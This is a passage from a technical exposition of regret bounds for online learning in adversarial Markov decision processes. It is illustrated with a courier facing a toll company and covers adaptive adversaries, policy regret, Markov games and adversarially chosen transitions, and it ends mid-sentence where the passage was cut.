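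Guesses can help even against a comparator that changes every day. When tolls alternate between odd and even days, the path length is as large as it can be, and the bound without guesses is no better than the maximum possible loss. A courier who guesses the tolls of two days ago is right from the third day on, and the bound with guesses grows only as $\sqrt K$. The courier still has to choose a rule that fits the pattern, since guessing yesterday's tolls would be wrong every day.

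### Known transitions: the February 2026 bounds

The February 2026 paper by Li and colleagues (the group with Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, not the one with Zhao and Zhou) gave the first second-order and loss-path-length bounds for tabular MDPs. It assumes known transitions but only bandit feedback, and its upper bounds carry over to full information because the agent can ignore what it doesn't need. The regret against the best fixed policy is of order

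$$\sqrt{SA\,\min\{L^*,\ HK - L^*,\ F,\ W\}} + HSA,$$

up to logarithms, for the version that optimizes over occupancy measures.

The guess also reduces the variance of the loss estimates. Suppose the courier drives a road one day in twenty, its toll is 0.6, and the guess is 0.5. Plain importance weighting estimates the toll as 12 on days when the courier drives the road and 0 on other days. The optimistic estimate applies the weight only to the guess's error of 0.1 and adds the result to the guess, which gives 2.5 on days when the courier drives the road and 0.5 on other days. Both estimates average 0.6, the true toll. After each visit to a road, the guess for that road moves part of the way towards the observed toll, then stays the same until the next visit.

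For the swap, the square root is only about 100, but the comparator is again a fixed policy that loses 50,000. A small $W$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the courier will switch roads; that guarantee requires a dynamic regret bound.

Lower bounds of order $\sqrt{SAL^*}$ and $\sqrt{SAF}$ show that the dependence on $L^*$ and $F$ is optimal under bandit feedback. Li and colleagues prove them with an adversary that poses a hard problem in the first part of the run and then sets all losses to zero. For the loss path length, the lower bound is $\sqrt{HW}$, which leaves a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{SA/H}$ to the upper bound.

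### When the losses are random after all

If each day's tolls are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a courier with the full list and a map can follow the policy that has been best so far. If one policy is strictly best on average, the chance of picking a different one falls exponentially with time, and the total regret eventually stops growing. But this rule is deterministic, so an adversary could make it lose almost everything. A *best-of-both-worlds* algorithm has near-optimal guarantees whether the tolls are random or adversarial, without being told which.

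The February algorithm has this property. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the expected additional loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of the best action and acting optimally afterwards. With random losses, the same algorithm that has the bound above also has regret of order

$$U = \sum_s \sum_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} \frac{H^2 \ln K}{\Delta(s,a)},$$

plus a term of order $HSA\ln K$. If an adversary also alters the random losses by a total of $C$, the regret increases by at most order $\sqrt{UC}$, so a little tampering does limited damage.

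If all 80 wrong roads have a gap of 0.5, $U$ is about 147,000 for the courier's 10,000 days, which exceeds the maximum possible loss. Because $U$ grows only logarithmically, it eventually becomes smaller than the worst-case bound, but this takes about three million days, ignoring constants. Before that, a bound based on the variance of the tolls may be more useful. If the variances along any route add up to at most $v$ in expectation, the regret is also at most of order $\sqrt{SAvK}$, up to logarithms. This bound is smaller when tolls vary less from day to day, even if the gaps are tiny.

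### Unknown transitions: the June 2026 bounds

In June 2026, Li and colleagues extended these results to unknown transitions, using local updates. Under full information, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H^2SA\,\min\{L^*,\ HK-L^*,\ F,\ W\}} + \sqrt{S^2A\,J} + HS^3A^{3/2},$$

up to logarithms. The new quantity $J$ measures how much the unknown transitions matter. It is essentially the variance of the agent's remaining loss over the possible next states, added up along its route and over all episodes. If every road always leads to the same place, $J$ is zero. It is also small when the places a road might lead to have similar remaining losses. At its maximum of $H^2K$, the bound returns to the rate of UC-O-REPS.

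A term like this is unavoidable, because the lower bound of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ for unknown dynamics holds even when the losses never change and $F$ and $W$ are both zero. But a small $L^*$ does limit the regret from learning the transitions. A policy with a low total loss can have only a small variance, and Li and colleagues show that $J$ is at most $H$ times the sum of $L^*$ and the regret. The first-order bound therefore needs no separate transition term.

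With random losses, the regret is of order

$$\frac{H^2S^2A\ln^2K}{\Delta_{\min}} + HS^3A^{3/2}\ln^2K,$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. Fixed losses are a special case of random ones, so this seems to contradict the lower bound of order $\sqrt K$. The lower bound, however, comes from an environment whose gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ as the run gets longer, and dividing by such a gap brings the factor $\sqrt K$ back. Logarithmic regret is possible only if the gap stays fixed while $K$ grows.

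For the courier, the additive term is 3.3 million even without its logarithms, so neither of the June bounds gives a nontrivial guarantee until several hundred thousand days have passed.

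## Opponents that react to the agent

In most of the examples so far, the toll company could have fixed all its price lists before the first day. Now suppose it reads the courier's trip log every night and uses it to set the next day's tolls.

With known dynamics, the log doesn't help the company raise the courier's regret. The policies of Hedge and O-REPS depend only on past loss functions, and their regret bounds hold for each sequence of loss functions, including one the company chooses day by day. The company may even see that day's policy before it sets the tolls, as long as it sets them before the courier draws the first road. The tolls the courier actually pays then differ from the expected tolls by amounts that average zero, given everything before them. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that these differences add up to more than about 1,520 over 10,000 days is at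 most 1%.

It matters whether the opponent sets the losses before or after seeing the agent's current position. Even-Dar and colleagues measure the agent's loss as an expectation over its possible positions, and they remark that using a specific trajectory instead "makes the adversary too powerful". For example, suppose the process never restarts and every road leads to one of the 40 junctions at random. A company that sees where the courier is standing can charge 1 at that junction and nothing elsewhere. The courier then loses 100,000 in 100,000 steps, whatever algorithm it uses, while any fixed policy, on its own random path, would be at the junction with the charge one time in 40 and lose about 2,500.

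With unknown dynamics, the courier's policy also depends on the random outcomes of its past trips, which the company has seen. If the company knows the true diversion probabilities, it can choose tolls based on the errors in the courier's estimates. The proof must therefore cover every loss sequence the adversary might choose in response, as He stresses for linear MDPs. The bounds for UC-O-REPS, OPPO and Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm still hold against such an adversary, but those for APO-MVP and the 2026 reduction do not.

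### Regret against the losses that occurred

Even where the bound holds, it is less informative, because ordinary regret evaluates the comparator on the losses that occurred, which the company chose in reaction to the agent. The comparator is thus like a courier who drives other roads while the company keeps reacting to the agent's original trips.

Policy regret instead charges the comparator the losses it would have provoked. Write $V^\pi(\ell)$ for the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in an episode with loss function $\ell$, and $\ell_k[\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{k-1}]$ for the loss function that the adversary picks in episode $k$ after the agent has played those policies. Then

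$$R_K^{\text{pol}} = \sum_{k=1}^K V^{\pi_k}\big(\ell_k[\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{k-1}]\big) - \min_\pi \sum_{k=1}^K V^{\pi}\big(\ell_k[\pi,\dots,\pi]\big).$$

If the adversary is oblivious, the brackets make no difference and the two kinds of regret agree.

Otherwise ordinary regret can be zero while policy regret grows in proportion to $K$. Suppose all roads are free on the first day. If the courier leaves the depot by the left road that morning, the company charges 1 on every road from then on. If not, every road stays free. All roads have the same toll on any given day, so all policies lose the same amount and ordinary regret is zero. But a courier who starts with Hedge takes the left road on the first day with probability one third, and so expects to pay about 33,300 over 10,000 days. A courier who always goes right pays nothing, so the policy regret is about 33,300.

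No algorithm can avoid this, because the company can choose as the trigger whichever road the agent is most likely to take first. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* proves this way that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. It also points out that an agent can have low ordinary regret while performing badly. If some action always causes every action to have a loss of 1 in the next round, an agent that repeats it has almost no regret, because all the alternatives have the same loss.

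The prisoner's dilemma shows the same conflict between two learners. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) has a version in which two players who keep their ordinary regret low end up defecting, for an average payoff of 0.2 each. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they get 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have given a higher payoff. In a real game, the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

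*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some settings, any play with small external regret must have large policy regret, and vice versa. Both can be small when the opponent is a self-interested player that uses a suitable learning algorithm.

### Opponents with short memories

Low policy regret becomes possible if the losses depend only on the agent's current choice and its last $m$ choices. The 2012 paper by Arora and co-authors turns any bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by holding each choice for a batch of $B$ rounds. The algorithm receives only the batch's average loss and treats the batch as one round. In the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the losses may still depend on choices from earlier batches. After that, they equal the losses the agent would incur if it had always made the current choice.

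If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds against an adaptive adversary, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

$$B\,R(K/B) + \frac{Km}{B} + B.$$

For an algorithm with $R(J)$ of order $\sqrt J$, the best batch length is of order $K^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $K^{2/3}$. With three options, a memory of one round and 10,000 rounds in total, batches of eight rounds give a bound of about 2,600 on the policy regret.

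Full information does not improve this rate. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves a lower bound of $(K-1)^{2/3}/40$ for an opponent with a memory of two rounds. The agent chooses between two options, each with a hidden loss. The first option's hidden loss follows a random walk, and the second's follows the same walk shifted up or down by $K^{-1/3}$. In each round, the opponent assigns both options the same loss, which is the hidden loss of the agent's previous choice, plus 1 if that choice differed from the one before it.

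Seeing the loss of both options doesn't help here, because the two losses are always equal. An agent that stays with one option sees only a random walk, and learns about the shift only when it switches. It needs on the order of $K^{2/3}$ switches to find the better option, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it switches less, it is likely to lose an extra $K^{-1/3}$ per round in a large share of the rounds, which also adds up to order $K^{2/3}$. Similarly, the courier's evening list gives today's price for every road, but not what those prices would have been if the courier had driven differently yesterday.

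The random walk can leave the interval from 0 to 1, which the usual theory doesn't allow. Dekel and co-authors fixed this in the underlying bandit bound in 2014, but the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Switching costs alone are easier to handle, since full information still allows regret of order $\sqrt K$ if the opponent is otherwise oblivious.

An opponent's short memory helps the agent much less in an MDP, because the agent has so many policies to try. Suppose the company sees the courier's policy each day. It makes all roads free on the day after the courier follows one secret policy, and charges 1 on every road on other days. The company only has to remember one day, but the courier may have to try a large share of the $3^{40}$ deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a lower bound of this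 kind, of order $\min\{K, \text{number of policies}\}$, for games in which the opponent also influences the transitions. They recover a $\sqrt K$ rate by assuming the opponent follows an unchanging rule and responds similarly to similar policies. The company violates the second condition because it responds differently to the secret policy than to policies close to it.

What the opponent remembers also matters. A company that keeps only yesterday's records can still punish the agent forever if those records include its own tolls, since it can charge 1 today because it charged 1 yesterday. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) therefore considers opponents who forget everything at fixed intervals, such as temporary staff whom a hospital replaces after a few audits.

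### What low regret secures in a zero-sum game

Ordinary regret still provides one useful guarantee against an opponent that reacts. Let $\mathcal L$ be the set of loss functions from which the opponent can choose, and let

$$v = \min_\pi \max_{\ell \in \mathcal L} V^\pi(\ell)$$

be the *minimax value*, the lowest expected loss per episode that the agent could guarantee with a single policy. The argument has four steps.

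1. Some fixed policy $\pi^\circ$ loses at most $v$ on every loss function in $\mathcal L$.
2. All the losses that occurred belong to $\mathcal L$, so $\pi^\circ$ loses at most $Kv$ on them.
3. The best fixed policy in hindsight loses no more than $\pi^\circ$.
4. The agent loses at most $R_K$ more than the best fixed policy, and so at most $Kv + R_K$.

The second step avoids the problem with the comparator because the guarantee for $\pi^\circ$ covers whatever the opponent might choose, including losses chosen in reaction to the agent rather than to $\pi^\circ$. The opponent also doesn't have to be trying to make the agent lose.

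Suppose the law lets the company charge a toll, of at most 1, on only one of the three roads at each junction. A courier who picks every road with equal probability pays at most one third per step on average, so $v$ is about 3.33 a day. The regret bound for the softened local update was about 2,340, so a courier using that update pays at most about 35,700 over 10,000 days, however the company reacts to the trip log. Without the law, $v$ is 10, which is the most a courier could pay in a day anyway, so the grudge over the left road doesn't contradict the guarantee.

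In an MDP, the argument works only if the regret bound holds against an adaptive adversary and the opponent fixes each episode's losses before the episode starts. The opponent must also be unable to influence the transitions, since otherwise step 4 fails for the algorithms described so far.

If $\mathcal L$ is convex and closed, $v$ is the right target, because the opponent can then keep any algorithm's expected loss at or above $v$ per episode. The expected loss $\langle q, \ell\rangle$ is linear in the occupancy measure and in the loss function, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem $\mathcal L$ contains a single loss function on which every policy loses at least $v$. Under the toll law, this loss function is a toll of one third on every road, which the company can produce on average by choosing the expensive road at random.

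### An adversary that is also learning

The toll company might itself be trying to maximize its income with a low-regret algorithm. Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, study this case for a process that never restarts, where the company chooses mixtures of $L$ given loss functions. They prove that if the agent runs MDP-E, its policy regret after $T$ steps is of order

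$$\tau^2\sqrt{T\ln A} + \sqrt{T\ln L}.$$

The two terms come from the minimax value. By the argument above, the agent loses at most $v$ per step plus its own regret, which gives the first term. If the agent had instead played a fixed policy throughout, some loss function would have given that policy a loss of at least $v$ per step, and a company with low regret would have earned nearly as much as it would by always choosing that function. The comparator therefore loses at least $v$ per step minus the company's regret, which gives the second term.

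The company that holds a grudge does not satisfy the assumption, because when the courier avoids the left road, the company leaves every road free forever and its own regret grows linearly. When both learners have low regret, their average strategies also converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling, but Dinh and colleagues give a separate algorithm that makes them converge.

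### Markov games

In a *Markov game*, the opponent also acts at every step, and the loss and the next state depend on both players' actions. For example, company staff might lower a barrier at each junction just as the courier turns off. The rules of the game never change, but whenever the opponent changes its policy, the agent faces different transition probabilities and losses.

The regret the agent can achieve then depends on what it sees. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) consider an opponent that reveals its whole policy after each episode. The agent can then estimate what any of its own policies would have lost, much as the courier can from a toll list. Their algorithm runs Hedge over all deterministic policies with optimistic value estimates, and its regret against the best fixed policy is of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$, where $A$ counts pairs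 of actions. (The paper's bound is $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK} = H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ because its $S$ counts the states per step.) But the algorithm has to keep a weight for every policy, and Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can have sublinear regret in this setting unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

If the agent sees only the opponent's actions, competing with the best fixed policy takes exponentially many episodes in the worst case. The introduction to a November 2026 paper on these games states the opposite, but the results it cites concern a weaker benchmark, the minimax value of the game. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) achieve regret against the minimax value of order $\sqrt K$ when the agent sees the opponent's actions, and $K^{2/3}$ when it doesn't.

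| What the agent sees of the opponent | Regret against the best fixed policy | Regret against the minimax value |
|---|---|---|
| Its policy, after each episode | $\sqrt K$, but hard to compute | $\sqrt K$ |
| Its actions | exponential in $H$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Neither | exponential in $H$ | $K^{2/3}$ efficiently, $\sqrt K$ with exponential computation |

The last entry dates from 2026. In February, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, introduced a benchmark between the two columns. It is the value of a game in which the opponent, at each state, may use only the action probabilities it really used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, this is the loss of the agent's best response. If it uses enough different policies, the benchmark approaches the ordinary minimax value. Their algorithm has regret of order

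$$\min\big\{\sqrt K + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\},$$

showing only the dependence on $K$ and the opponent's changes. Here $C$ measures how far the opponent's play strays from a fixed strategy, and $L$ is now the number of times it switches policy. The agent needs to know neither. In the worst case $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the rate is still $K^{2/3}$.

That rate came from value estimates that lag behind the opponent. Suppose a junction late in the route has a loss of 0 for 9,536 days and 1 for the last 464. A running average over all visits never exceeds 0.05, so over those last days the learner at the depot receives estimated losses totaling about 11, while the courier incurs 464. Averaging over fewer visits reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier, and the best compromise gives $K^{2/3}$.

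In November, *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removed this obstacle and proved a regret bound of $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ against the February benchmark, even if the opponent reacts to everything the agent has done. This is a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ above the best known lower bound. The algorithm maintains a large set of candidate tables of future losses, each with its own policy. It evaluates the candidates by the losses of whole episodes, then mixes their policies differently at each state so that the local estimates stay close to the agent's actual losses. For the courier's map, the set could contain up to $10^{200}$ tables, and finding an efficient algorithm with the $\sqrt K$ rate remains an open problem.

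### Planning for the worst case instead

Even-Dar and colleagues describe Nilim and El Ghaoui's version of a *robust MDP*, in which the planner knows the rewards and a convex set that contains the transition probabilities. Nature picks the probabilities from this set, either once or anew at every step. The planner computes the policy with the best worst-case performance and does not change it in response to what happens afterwards.

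The toll law lets us compare a robust courier with a low-regret one when the losses are uncertain instead of the transitions. The robust courier picks roads uniformly at random and pays about 33,300 if the company charges the full toll allowed at each junction, even if it charges for the same road every day. A low-regret courier soon avoids that road and pays at most about 2,340. This courier's worst-case guarantee is slightly weaker, 35,700 instead of 33,300, and there is no useful guarantee for any single day. A courier who has come to rely on one road at each junction can pay nearly 10 on the day the company moves the tolls there, while the robust courier never expects to pay more than 3.33 in a day. Unlike the low-regret courier, the robust courier must also know the law in advance.

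Appel and Kosoy combined the two approaches in 2025 and obtained regret of order $\sqrt K$ in a robust setting where the opponent can respond to the agent's action at each step. Liu and colleagues point out in their February paper that the benchmark is also weaker, because it is the value of a game in which the opponent moves second.

### What resets rule out

In the episodic model, the courier starts each morning at the depot with the same map, so a mistake can add at most $H$ to the loss and cannot by itself make later days harder. The company's grudge over the left road can still make them harder, because the company remembers what the courier did after the map resets.

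Without resets, the environment alone can cause the same damage. Suppose the courier must take one of two unmarked roads on the first day, and one leads to a ravine with no way back. The loss is 10 on every later day in the ravine and 0 elsewhere. If the ravine is equally likely to be at the end of either road, any courier's expected loss is about 50,000 over 10,000 days, while the right fixed policy loses nothing. Full information about the losses doesn't help because the toll list doesn't show where the roads lead.

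Theories without resets therefore need another assumption that makes mistakes temporary. MDP-E relies on the mixing time, after which the agent's position hardly depends on its earlier policies. Arora and co-authors rely on the opponent's short memory, which they compare to Ryabko and Hutter's 2008 result that an agent can eventually learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. The exploration methods for unknown transitions also depend on resets to make mistakes temporary. Their bonuses send the courier down roads because the data about them are poor, and the regret bounds count each such trip as at most one bad day.

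## Transition probabilities chosen by an adversary

So far the adversary has chosen only the losses. Suppose it now also chooses the transition probabilities before each episode. Episode $k$ then has its own transition probabilities $P_k$ and losses $\ell_k$, and $V_k^\pi$ is the expected loss of policy $\pi$ under both. The regret is defined as before, using these new values. The comparator is still one fixed policy, but a single backward pass of dynamic programming no longer finds it, because the episodes can't be combined into one MDP.

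### Why the efficient algorithms fail

Local updates rely on the value-difference identity, which weights each state by how often the comparator policy visits it. If the transition probabilities change, these weights change too, so an adversary who chooses the transitions can control when each state has a large weight.

For example, suppose every route passes junction X on odd days and no route reaches it on even days. One road out of X has a toll of 0 on odd days and 1 on even days. A second road has the reverse, and a third always has a toll of 1. The copy of Hedge at X receives the losses from every day. The first two roads have equal total tolls after each even day, so the copy gives them equal probability whenever the courier arrives. Over 5,000 odd days, the courier pays about 2,500 in tolls at X. A policy that always takes the first road pays nothing there, so the regret grows in proportion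 to $K$.

Ignoring the days when nobody can reach X would fix this example. But in general, whether a day matters at X depends on which roads the comparator took earlier that day, and the copy at X doesn't have that information.

O-REPS has a different problem because its flow constraints contain the transition probabilities. The polytope of occupancy measures therefore changes every day, and a fixed policy has a different occupancy measure each time.

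Averaging the transition probabilities over all days doesn't help either. Suppose a route goes through junction A on odd days and junction B on even days. The road out of A leads to a free district on odd days and an expensive one on even days, while the road out of B leads to the expensive district on odd days and the free one on even days. A courier on this route never pays a toll. In the averaged model, the route reaches each junction half the time, and each road out leads to the expensive district half the time, so the model predicts a toll on half of the days.

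### Regret with published maps

Hedge over policies has neither problem. If the company publishes the day's map along with the tolls every evening, the courier can still compute the loss each policy would have had that day, which is the only input Hedge requires. The regret bound is the same as on a fixed map, $H\sqrt{KS\ln A/2}$, or about 4,690 for the courier.

This bound is the best possible up to a constant when the transition probabilities change, because Schlisselberg and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{SK\log A}$ in their 2026 paper on partially adversarial transitions. Better algorithms can replace $S$ with a logarithm if the transition probabilities are fixed.

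The construction divides the run into blocks of days, one for each junction in the first half of the route. During a block, all roads lead to that block's junction, where the courier has to choose among $A$ roads. Each road leads either to a district where every remaining step has a toll or to a free district, and its destination can change from day to day. The courier therefore has an ordinary choice among $A$ options with losses of order $H$, repeated for about $K/S$ days, and must expect regret of order $H\sqrt{(K/S)\log A}$. Summing over about $S$ blocks gives the lower bound of order $H\sqrt{SK\log A}$. The regret adds up this way because each junction matters only during its own block, and the other days contain no information about it. On a fixed map with known transitions, every evening's toll list helps the courier at every junction.

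The losses in this construction never change, so changing the transitions is enough to give the bound. The paper adds that the bound also holds if the agent knows each day's transitions in advance. The construction as written doesn't show this, because a courier who knew where the roads led that day could pick a free one. The claim becomes true if the roads lead to fixed, separate districts and the tolls there change instead, which is how the paper treats bandit feedback on losses.

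The difference is large on big maps. With a million junctions, Hedge's bound exceeds the maximum possible loss for about the first 550,000 days, and the lower bound means no algorithm can do much better. On a fixed, known map of the same size, the softened local update guarantees regret of at most 2,340 over 10,000 days.

### Learning parity with noise

Hedge over policies must update $3^{40}$ weights every evening. There are ways to avoid this when the map is fixed, but probably none when it changes. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour claimed a hardness result in 2004, but Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) pointed out a gap in its proof. The proof assumed that the learner commits to a deterministic policy before seeing the current state, but a learner only has to choose an action in the state it is in. The claim was withdrawn, and the question was open again for a time.

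The final version of *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) links the question to *learning parity with noise*. In this problem, each example consists of $n$ bits and a label. The label is 1 if the bits in a fixed, secret subset of the positions include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Noise then flips some of the labels, say one in ten. The task is to predict the labels of new examples.

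Without noise, linear algebra easily finds the subset from little more than $n$ examples. It does so by adding examples together, so with noise the errors add up as well. The sum of 50 labels, each wrong with probability 0.1, has the wrong parity with probability 0.49999, barely better than a coin flip. Trying every subset works but takes $2^n$ attempts, about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. In 2013 the fastest known algorithm took time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that the problem is hard.

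The reduction turns each example into one day's map. Two parallel streets, $a$ and $b$, run through the district, and the courier starts on street $a$.

1. At stage $i$, the courier can change streets if the $i$th bit is 1. If it is 0, both streets lead straight on.
2. After $n$ stages, the last road has a toll equal to the label if the courier is on street $a$, and 1 minus the label on street $b$. All other roads are free.

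For every subset there is a fixed policy that changes streets at the stages in the subset whenever it can. Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the subset contains the first three positions. The policy moves to street $b$ at the first stage, has to stay there at the second, and returns to $a$ at the third. It ends on $a$ because the bits in the subset include an even number of ones. In general, it ends on $b$ exactly when the parity is odd, so its loss is 1 on days when the parity differs from the label and 0 on other days.

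Any efficient algorithm with small regret would solve the parity problem. We can run it on these maps and predict 0 when it ends on street $a$ and 1 when it ends on street $b$, so that its toll is 1 exactly when the prediction is wrong. The policy for the secret subset pays the toll on one day in ten, so the algorithm's error rate must also fall to about one in ten. For 100 bits, the map has only 202 junctions.

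This result is conditional, since nobody has proved that the parity problem is hard. But it shows that the difficulty is computational, because Hedge over policies has small regret on the same maps after a modest number of days.

### Cases that remain tractable

In the published reduction, the algorithm sees the day's map before it chooses a route, and the adversary must control both the map and the tolls. If each road's toll is instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt K$, even compared with the best path on each day's map. This result depends on seeing the map in the morning. If the company publishes the map only in the evening, it can hide the label in the last transition instead of the last toll, by making the final road lead to either a toll booth or a free street depending on the label. The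 same reduction then works with tolls that never change.

The problem is also easier if the company has only a few maps. With $G$ different maps, another algorithm in the 2013 paper has regret of order $G\sqrt K$, showing only the dependence on $G$ and $K$. At each junction, the courier runs Hedge using only the past days whose maps agree with where today's roads have led so far. The algorithm doesn't need to know the maps or their number in advance. The bound becomes useless if nearly every day has a new map, which is the case the parity argument covers. The 2013 paper leaves open which numbers of maps in between allow efficient learning.

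An agent can also settle for a smaller comparison class. If the courier wants to do as well as the best of 1,000 chosen policies, Hedge over those policies has a regret bound of about 1,860, whatever the company does with the map. The 2013 paper extends this to a process that never restarts. If every map the adversary may choose satisfies the mixing condition of MDP-E, the regret after $T$ steps against $N$ policies is at most

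$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\ln N}+\ln N .$$

The algorithm is a variant of Hedge that usually keeps its previous policy and switches with probability at most about $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ per step. It has to switch rarely for the same reason that MDP-E has to change its policy slowly. The regret bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it compares the algorithm only with the best policy on the list.

### When the agent sees only its own path

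Suppose the learner is not told the transition probabilities and sees only the states it reaches in each episode. If the transition probabilities are fixed, the regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$ even when the learner sees only the losses of the state-action pairs it visits. Li and Tsuchiya now reach this rate with local updates as well. If the transition probabilities change between episodes, the regret can grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode.

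Tian and colleagues proved this in 2020 with a version of a combination lock that has two states per step and two actions. Schlisselberg and colleagues extended it to any number of actions. The company picks a secret sequence of $H$ roads, such as left, right, right, middle, and keeps it for the whole run. Each step has two junctions, and every day a separate coin flip for each step determines which junction is *good*.

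- From a good junction, the secret road for that step leads to the next good junction, and the other roads lead to the next bad one.
- From a bad junction, every road leads to the next bad junction.
- The only toll comes at the end of the day. It is 1 with probability $1/2$, or with the slightly lower probability $1/2-\varepsilon$ if the courier took the secret road at every step.

The courier sees which junction comes next but can't tell from it whether the choices so far were right, because the coin flips make both junctions equally likely either way. Only the final toll is informative, and it depends only on whether the whole sequence was correct. The courier therefore has to treat the $A^H$ sequences as unrelated options, and the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{A^HK}$, even though the comparator is a very simple policy that takes the same $H$ roads every day.

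Showing the learner the transition function just once would reveal the secret, because every action in the bad state leads to the same next state, while one action in the good state leads to a different next state from the others.

The next table compares the two kinds of feedback on this map with three roads per junction. It gives the number of days until the average regret falls to 0.1 per day, when a courier can lose at most 1 per day. The third column uses the lower bound without its constant, and the last column uses the upper bound for Hedge over policies.

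| Steps per day | Sequences of roads | Days, seeing only the path | Days, with published maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 24,300 | 550 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.9 million | 1,100 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 350 billion | 2,200 |
| 40 | $1.2\times10^{19}$ | $1.2\times10^{21}$ | 4,400 |

If the day is twice as long, the wait doubles when the maps are published. Without the maps, the courier has to tell apart the square of the original number of sequences.

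Schlisselberg and colleagues give each pair of junctions its own secret sequence and its own block of days, which raises the lower bound to order $\sqrt{A^H\bar SK}$, where $\bar S = S/H$ is the number of states per step. An algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy has regret matching this bound, up to logarithms and powers of $H$. After each day, it updates all the policies that would have taken the same roads as the courier at the junctions on the route, since they would all have had the same total toll. It divides this toll by the probability of having picked one of these policies. However many policies there are, they form at most $A^H$ such groups on a given day, and this is where the factor $A^H$ comes from.

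The same paper also separates the two kinds of feedback:

| Losses | Transitions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| published | published | $H\sqrt{SK\log A}$ | $H\sqrt{SK\log A}$ |
| own path only | published | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $S\sqrt{HAK\log A}$ |
| published | own path only | $\sqrt{A^{H-1}\bar SK}$ | $\sqrt{A^H\bar SK}$ |
| own path only | own path only | $\sqrt{A^H\bar SK}$ | $\sqrt{A^H\bar SK}$ |

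(The last two upper bounds leave out logarithms and powers of $H$.)

If the courier sees the transitions, the exponential factor disappears, even when the only tolls seen are those on the route taken. Seeing every toll but not the transitions barely helps. The company can publish the same toll list every evening, with a single toll booth, and let the courier's last transition decide whether the day ends there. The list then reveals nothing about the secret sequence. This uses one of the $H$ steps, so the exponent falls by one.

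### Policies with memory

When the transition probabilities are fixed, an agent gains nothing by remembering how it reached a state, because the probabilities of what follows depend only on that state and the agent's later actions. When an adversary changes the transition probabilities, the agent's path so far can reveal which ones are in use.

Suppose all routes pass junction A on odd days and junction B on even days, and then meet at junction C. One road out of C is free on odd days and has a toll of 1 on even days, and another does the reverse. Under a memoryless policy, which chooses a road based only on the current junction, the courier pays on half the days, or 5,000 times in all, but would never pay if the choice also depended on whether the route came through A or B. The courier could therefore have small regret against the best memoryless policy and still pay every second day.

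Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the agent with policies that may use the whole history of the episode. For an agent that sees only its own path, their algorithm has regret of order

$$\sqrt{(\bar SA)^HK},$$

and they prove a matching lower bound. For the courier, with four junctions per step, $(\bar SA)^H$ is about 62 billion. The corresponding factor for memoryless comparators, $A^H\bar S$, is about 236,000.

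Published maps no longer remove the exponential factor when the comparator has memory. In the first half of the day, the company can send the courier through any of $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences of junctions, whatever roads the courier picks. It can then make the best road in the second half depend on that sequence. A comparator with memory can choose a different road for each sequence, so to compete with it the courier has to solve 1,024 unrelated problems, each of which comes up on only about ten of the 10,000 days. The evening lists don't help, because the courier can't use the best road after one sequence to predict the best road after another.

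### A few adversarial steps

An adversary that can change every transition in every episode is an extreme case. Schlisselberg and colleagues give examples where only a few points are vulnerable, such as one router in a communication network or a few obstacles in a robot's path. In their model, the adversary controls the transitions at $m$ steps of each episode. The transitions at the other steps are unknown but fixed, and the losses can change everywhere. The agent observes only its own trajectory.

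Suppose the company controls only a bridge, which the courier crosses at step 4. A policy's visits beyond the bridge now change from day to day, but only because of what happens on the bridge. The paper separates the two parts. A *condition* $c$ records, for each adversarial step so far, the state, the action and the next state. The *conditioned occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a,c)$ is the probability of fulfilling the condition and then visiting $s$ and taking $a$, if the adversary's transitions always went as $c$ requires. Let $\varrho_k(c)$ be the probability of those transitions on day $k$. The ordinary occupancy measure is then

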